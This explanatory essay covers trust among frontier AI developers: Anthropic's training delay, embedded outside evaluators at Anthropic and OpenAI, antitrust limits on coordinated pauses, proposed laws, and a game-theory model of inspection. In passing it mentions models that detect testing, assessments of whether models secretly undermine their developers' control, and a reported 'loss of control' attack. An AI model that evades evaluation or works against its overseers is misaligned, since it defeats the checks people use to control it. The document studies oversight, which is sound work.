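The delay may also have slowed Anthropic less than it appears. A commenter called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) cites the prospectus's statement that training a frontier model can take weeks or months. A six-week gap could therefore easily fit within an ordinary schedule.

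Finally, Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, but still believes that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Another commenter, Jacob Young, argues that an employee would blow the whistle on a fake pause. These are good reasons to believe that the delay happened, but weaker reasons to believe that it hurt the company. An embedded evaluator could help by comparing Anthropic's summer schedule with its current one.

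Suppose an executive at OpenAI thinks Anthropic is 60% likely to be trustworthy. She reckons that a trustworthy company in Anthropic's position would have announced such a delay half the time, and that an exploiter would have done so a quarter of the time, for security or publicity, or because its schedule had slipped anyway. The announcement should then raise her estimate to 75%. If only one exploiter in 20 would have made the announcement, her estimate should rise to 94%. The delay is some evidence that Anthropic is trustworthy, and it would be much better evidence if outsiders could see what Anthropic gave up by delaying.

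Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back Mythos comes closer to being a costly signal. According to Tech Trenches, the company withheld the model from February to June, and Amodei says it probably gave up a significant part of its several-month lead by doing so. Because the model already existed, Anthropic also gave up sales.

### Restraint answered with words

During these months, rivals mostly responded to restraint with statements rather than action. Musk endorsed Amodei's September call without announcing a slowdown at xAI. Altman's promise of evaluators led to some action when OpenAI opened internal models to outside evaluators in November. That is the only clear case in which one developer made a public promise and a rival made the same promise in return, then acted on it.

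After OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common yardstick, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Anthropic could have reciprocated by publishing its own figures. Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* within hours of the essay on the pretraining delay, possibly in reply. In it, Altman and Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. They asked every frontier developer to make the same commitment but announced no new delay. OpenAI's essay was probably in preparation before the other appeared, so the two companies may have coordinated, or OpenAI may have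 chosen the date because it was ChatGPT's fourth birthday. Rivals can rely little on OpenAI's promise because it sets no threshold, date or penalty.

Google kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four in the Gemini 4 family between mid-October and 18 November, the last being Gemini 4 Neon, which Google says leads an index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the development that worried Amodei most. Rivals could take these releases as proof that Google won't reciprocate, though Google had probably trained much of the family before Anthropic disclosed its delay, and both Anthropic and OpenAI released models in the same month. Google's conduct also fits Hassabis's view that no company can slow down alone, so Google might still slow down if its rivals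 had to.

Any response by rivals to the pretraining delay would appear first in their training schedules, which outsiders can't see, and only months later in release dates. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down. By the end of November, after two pauses, a rival's delay and months of talks with Anthropic and Google, OpenAI complained similarly that it was still making major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

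## Whether inspection and law can take the place of trust

At the end of November, OpenAI wanted to know what standards its rivals followed, and Amodei wanted a law that would hold developers to standards. Either would let a developer slow down even if it distrusted its competitors. Anthropic gave outside assessors employee-like access in October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, so developers now have a little experience of inspection, but legislation has progressed much less.

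### How an embedded evaluator works

Until recently, outside testers usually saw a model only shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. Many dangers also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can examine by questioning a finished model. Some models also detect that they are being tested. The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 had the same weaknesses, because they covered only models already on sale.

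Anthropic's agreement with the non-profit METR comes closest to the arrangement Amodei proposed in September. Anthropic described the agreement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), and NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds details.

1. Anthropic chooses the evaluator. It looks for expertise in testing frontier models and for independence, which rules out anyone who owns shares in the company.
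2. Six METR employees get Anthropic laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models stay off limits.
3. The six question staff as well as reading documents. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues working on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.
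4. Anthropic can remove certain narrowly defined kinds of information from METR's assessment, but it can't veto the findings.
5. METR publishes the assessment. If it disagrees with a redaction, it can say so publicly without revealing what Anthropic took out.

Amodei compares evaluators to bank supervisors, and the largest American banks have government examiners working permanently on their premises. These examiners report to an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and they keep most of their findings confidential. A bank that worries about a reckless competitor relies on the agency to act. But METR can only publish its findings, so a rival developer that reads its report has to decide for itself what to do.

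The scale is also different. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents, and would judge the scheme by whether Anthropic adds evaluators as its models improve.

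Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the harsher objection that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, and also doubts METR's independence. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. The objection about authority is hard to answer without a law, but the doubt about independence looks weaker since 5 November, when METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report understated how fast its AI development was accelerating. Anthropic was then two weeks from selling shares to the public, and an evaluator beholden to the company would probably have waited.

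### What Anthropic and OpenAI have granted

Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks. METR had asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about the limits of its access.

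Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators, and METR is the only one in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing part of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that some evaluators have published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. A rival would have good reason to give Accenture's approval less weight than METR's.

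OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that all four are good choices but that Goodfire's role resembles contract work.

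Apollo has published the fullest terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models undermine their developers' control |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them | OpenAI approves the employees, though Apollo can suggest names |
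| Publication | Anthropic can redact a few kinds of information | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo finds no other proof, Apollo can say only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and that this limits its conclusions. A competitor reading the report would know that something was missing but not whether it mattered.

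Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the assessors' access falls short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, until the company dismissed him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both are quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

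OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved. Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The programme gives outsiders access to unreleased models and training records, which Anthropic's testers never had in 2025. But the assessors address only the questions that OpenAI agreed to, so a rival couldn't use their findings to check whether OpenAI had kept a promise about something else, such as a pause.

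### What outsiders can confirm

A pause in training should be among the easier promises to check from inside. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that METR learned when Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, in July, August to September, and September to October. An evaluator who receives such dates could notice if Anthropic began pretraining its next model before January, when the delay is due to end. METR's first assessment at OpenAI concentrates on a single training run, so it couldn't rule out a simultaneous one. People without inside access have to take either company's word.

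The evaluators would also need a precise definition of the promise. Anthropic's delay covers only pretraining. Its 14-day wait before using a new model to help build its successors doesn't apply to safety research, so someone would have to decide whether a project that makes a model both safer and more capable counts as safety research.

Limits on computing power are harder to check from outside. Anthropic's prospectus discloses huge contracts for computing, but these don't show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. METR saw enough internal data to say confidently that faster growth in training compute had not caused the recent acceleration, and it could publish that conclusion even though Anthropic treats compute figures as commercially sensitive. Even an insider might miss a training run on machines that the company rented separately and left out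 of its records.

A limit on capability is the hardest to verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the developers had agreed that no one's rate of progress should more than double, METR could not have determined whether Anthropic had complied, because the interval includes values on both sides of 2. Other measures produced very different results. For example, employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

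Another problem with perplexity, the measure OpenAI proposed, is that companies calculate it differently. Suppose two models predict the same page equally well, with a total error of 200. One company's software splits the page into 250 pieces, for an average error of 0.80 per piece, and the other's splits it into 200, for an average of 1.00. On OpenAI's published chart, that difference is about the gap between its newest models and GPT-3.5. A referee could avoid the problem by averaging over characters instead of pieces and giving every model the same unpublished text.

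Even when an evaluator reaches a clear conclusion, others may be unable to check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and METR said that the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

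The verdict can also come late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered whether Anthropic's models of 15 July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. It appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks later. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed little catastrophic risk. But a developer could lose its whole lead in 16 weeks, and a careful company needs more trust in its rivals when detection is slow.

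### Agreements that competition law puts at risk

The developers could hire a shared inspector and agree on what each would do if the inspector found a breach, but the Sherman Act makes this legally risky. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They condemn a few kinds per se, without considering the justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a coordinated pause has this form.

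He applies the law to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous abilities would stop work on it, and the others would stop work on similar models until they had dealt with the danger. The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange these pauses.

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself to pause, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
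| Each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, whose findings trigger pauses | Moderate: one company's failed test still restricts another's output |
| The companies sign an agreement to pause | High: a court might condemn it without considering safety |
| A statute requires them all to stop at a set threshold | Very little, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Safety might not be an acceptable defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineers' work. The Supreme Court rejected this as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on outsiders. But the developers would have to risk years of litigation and triple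 damages to find out.

The commitments, notification, verification and penalties that would make a pause hold are also what a plaintiff would use to prove that an agreement existed. The law therefore leaves companies free to slow down alone, which requires the most trust, but discourages arrangements that would require less. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so they share an inspector of sorts. Neither has publicly tied its pace to what METR finds at the other. This avoids Felstead's second arrangement, but it also means that METR's findings at one company don't trigger a slowdown at the other.

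Felstead suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issue new guidelines explaining when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. By late June the two agencies had opened a public inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect safety work. Guidelines would help only partly, because even if the agencies promised not to sue, state attorneys general and customers still could, as four consumers did in September. The limited exemption in the Senate covers sharing data about threats and wouldn't protect a slowdown. A statute imposing the slowdown would remove the problem most cleanly, though in June Felstead saw no sign that one was coming.

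The FTC is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry into the AI developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Unlike METR, the FTC can legally compel a company to hand over documents. But it usually keeps what it gathers confidential while it investigates, so the inquiry gives rivals no timely information about one another.

### Nuclear operators and chemical companies

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set common standards without government oversight. Askell and colleagues compare two other American industries that show what such a body might achieve.

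Nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its teams inspect and grade each plant, and operators' chief executives learn one another's grades in private. The grades affect what a plant pays for insurance. INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a reactor down.

The chemical industry's trade association adopted Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on pollution and safety, but for years the association had no explicit penalty for breaking them. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than other chemical companies did. A company could apparently gain the reputation of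 membership without following the codes, so observers could infer little about a company's behavior from its membership.

Like nuclear operators, frontier developers could all suffer from a disaster at one company. But electricity companies in INPO's early years mostly served separate regions. A plant with a bad grade didn't lose customers to a competitor, so operators risked little by being frank with one another. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same customers, and no regulator can yet close either of them down. Until one can, the standards authority seems more likely to repeat the chemical industry's experience than the nuclear industry's.

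### The White House Accord and proposals for a law

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so, like Responsible Care, it depends on members keeping their promises.

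The Accord has had some effect. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its agreements with the four assessors to the Accord. Mowshowitz thinks those agreements plausibly satisfy it, but he worries that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September. An agreement that everyone can sign may have given OpenAI an easier standard than the one its chief executive had set.

Amodei's November essay proposes turning most of this into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* gives details of his five principles:

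- Developers would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block any that it judged unsafe.
- Every frontier developer would take in embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
- A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones.
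- Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

The first and third principles mainly produce information, while the other three would do more to replace trust because they would stop a careless company from gaining by its carelessness. Anthropic's own waiting period is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period that Amodei suggests for everyone. A company in an assurance game would behave in much the same way, accepting a short wait alone and a longer one if its rivals had to wait too. But a company that simply preferred a short wait would also do this, so the gap by itself does little to show which kind of company Anthropic is.

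Amodei also wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. Embedded evaluators might partly address his worry that companies could game their risk reports, because the evaluators could compare a report with what they saw inside the company.

The statement that Altman and Brockman published the same day contains far less that a legislator could use. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further than Amodei, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Some safety experts say Amodei's rules wouldn't stop the most dangerous advances.

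None of this is close to becoming law. Federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill. But Trump can veto it (Punto Informatico, *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*), and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

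States can act sooner. In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit could make carelessness more expensive for every developer if California wins, but a court will judge the incidents long after they happened.

### How far checks lower the trust a company needs

The threshold formula shows how inspection can partly replace trust in a rival. Return to the company that gets 10 from mutual care, 8 from racing alone, 4 from mutual racing and 0 from being careful alone. Without inspection, it must be 67% confident that its rival will be careful. Now suppose both companies have evaluators who catch a cheat with probability q, early enough for the other side to start racing too. A cheat who is caught gets 4 instead of 8, and the careful company gets 4 instead of 0. The trust threshold becomes

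p* = (4 − 4q) / 6

An evaluator with a 50% chance of catching a cheat in time halves the threshold to 0.33, and one with a 90% chance cuts it to 0.07. Inspection can even help in a prisoner's dilemma. If T is 5 in the first matrix, an evaluator with more than a 25% chance of catching a cheat in time turns the game into an assurance game.

But the company now has to estimate q, which requires a different kind of trust. Suppose it thinks the evaluator is 80% likely to notice a breach, 90% likely to get the finding past the other company's redactions, and 60% likely to publish in time. Then q is about 0.43 and the threshold is 0.38. If findings usually come out months late and the chance of timely publication is only 20%, the threshold rises to 0.57, not far below its original value. Faster publication would help this company more than a more thorough evaluator.

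An evaluator can also be wrong in the other direction. METR thought it plausible but not certain that Anthropic's July models had crossed the early warning threshold. If rivals had agreed to resume racing whenever anyone crossed it, they would have had to risk either ignoring a real breach or ending the arrangement over a false alarm.

Relying on laws requires trust in the government that enforces them. In the same example, a penalty must take at least 4 points on average from a careless company before its rival can stop worrying about it. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the penalty has to be 8 points. A company that expects the government to overlook a favoured competitor's violations would put the chance of punishment much lower. It might also fear that the government would misuse its power against the company itself. Amodei would let the government block unsafe models,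 although in February the Pentagon planned to label Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company limited military use. He evidently thinks the power justifies the risk of misuse, but a rival with worse relations with the government in power might not.

Inspection and law do nothing about a developer they don't cover. If a company completely trusts four inspected rivals but has a fifth that nobody inspects, it still needs to be 67% confident in the fifth, assuming the fifth is close enough to overtake it. An American law would cover Meta, whatever Zuckerberg thinks of a slowdown, but not Alibaba or DeepSeek. Amodei's third step, coordination with China, has so far produced an incident hotline between the two governments, which he welcomes. The governments can use it to report accidents, but not to check how fast each other's companies are training their next models.
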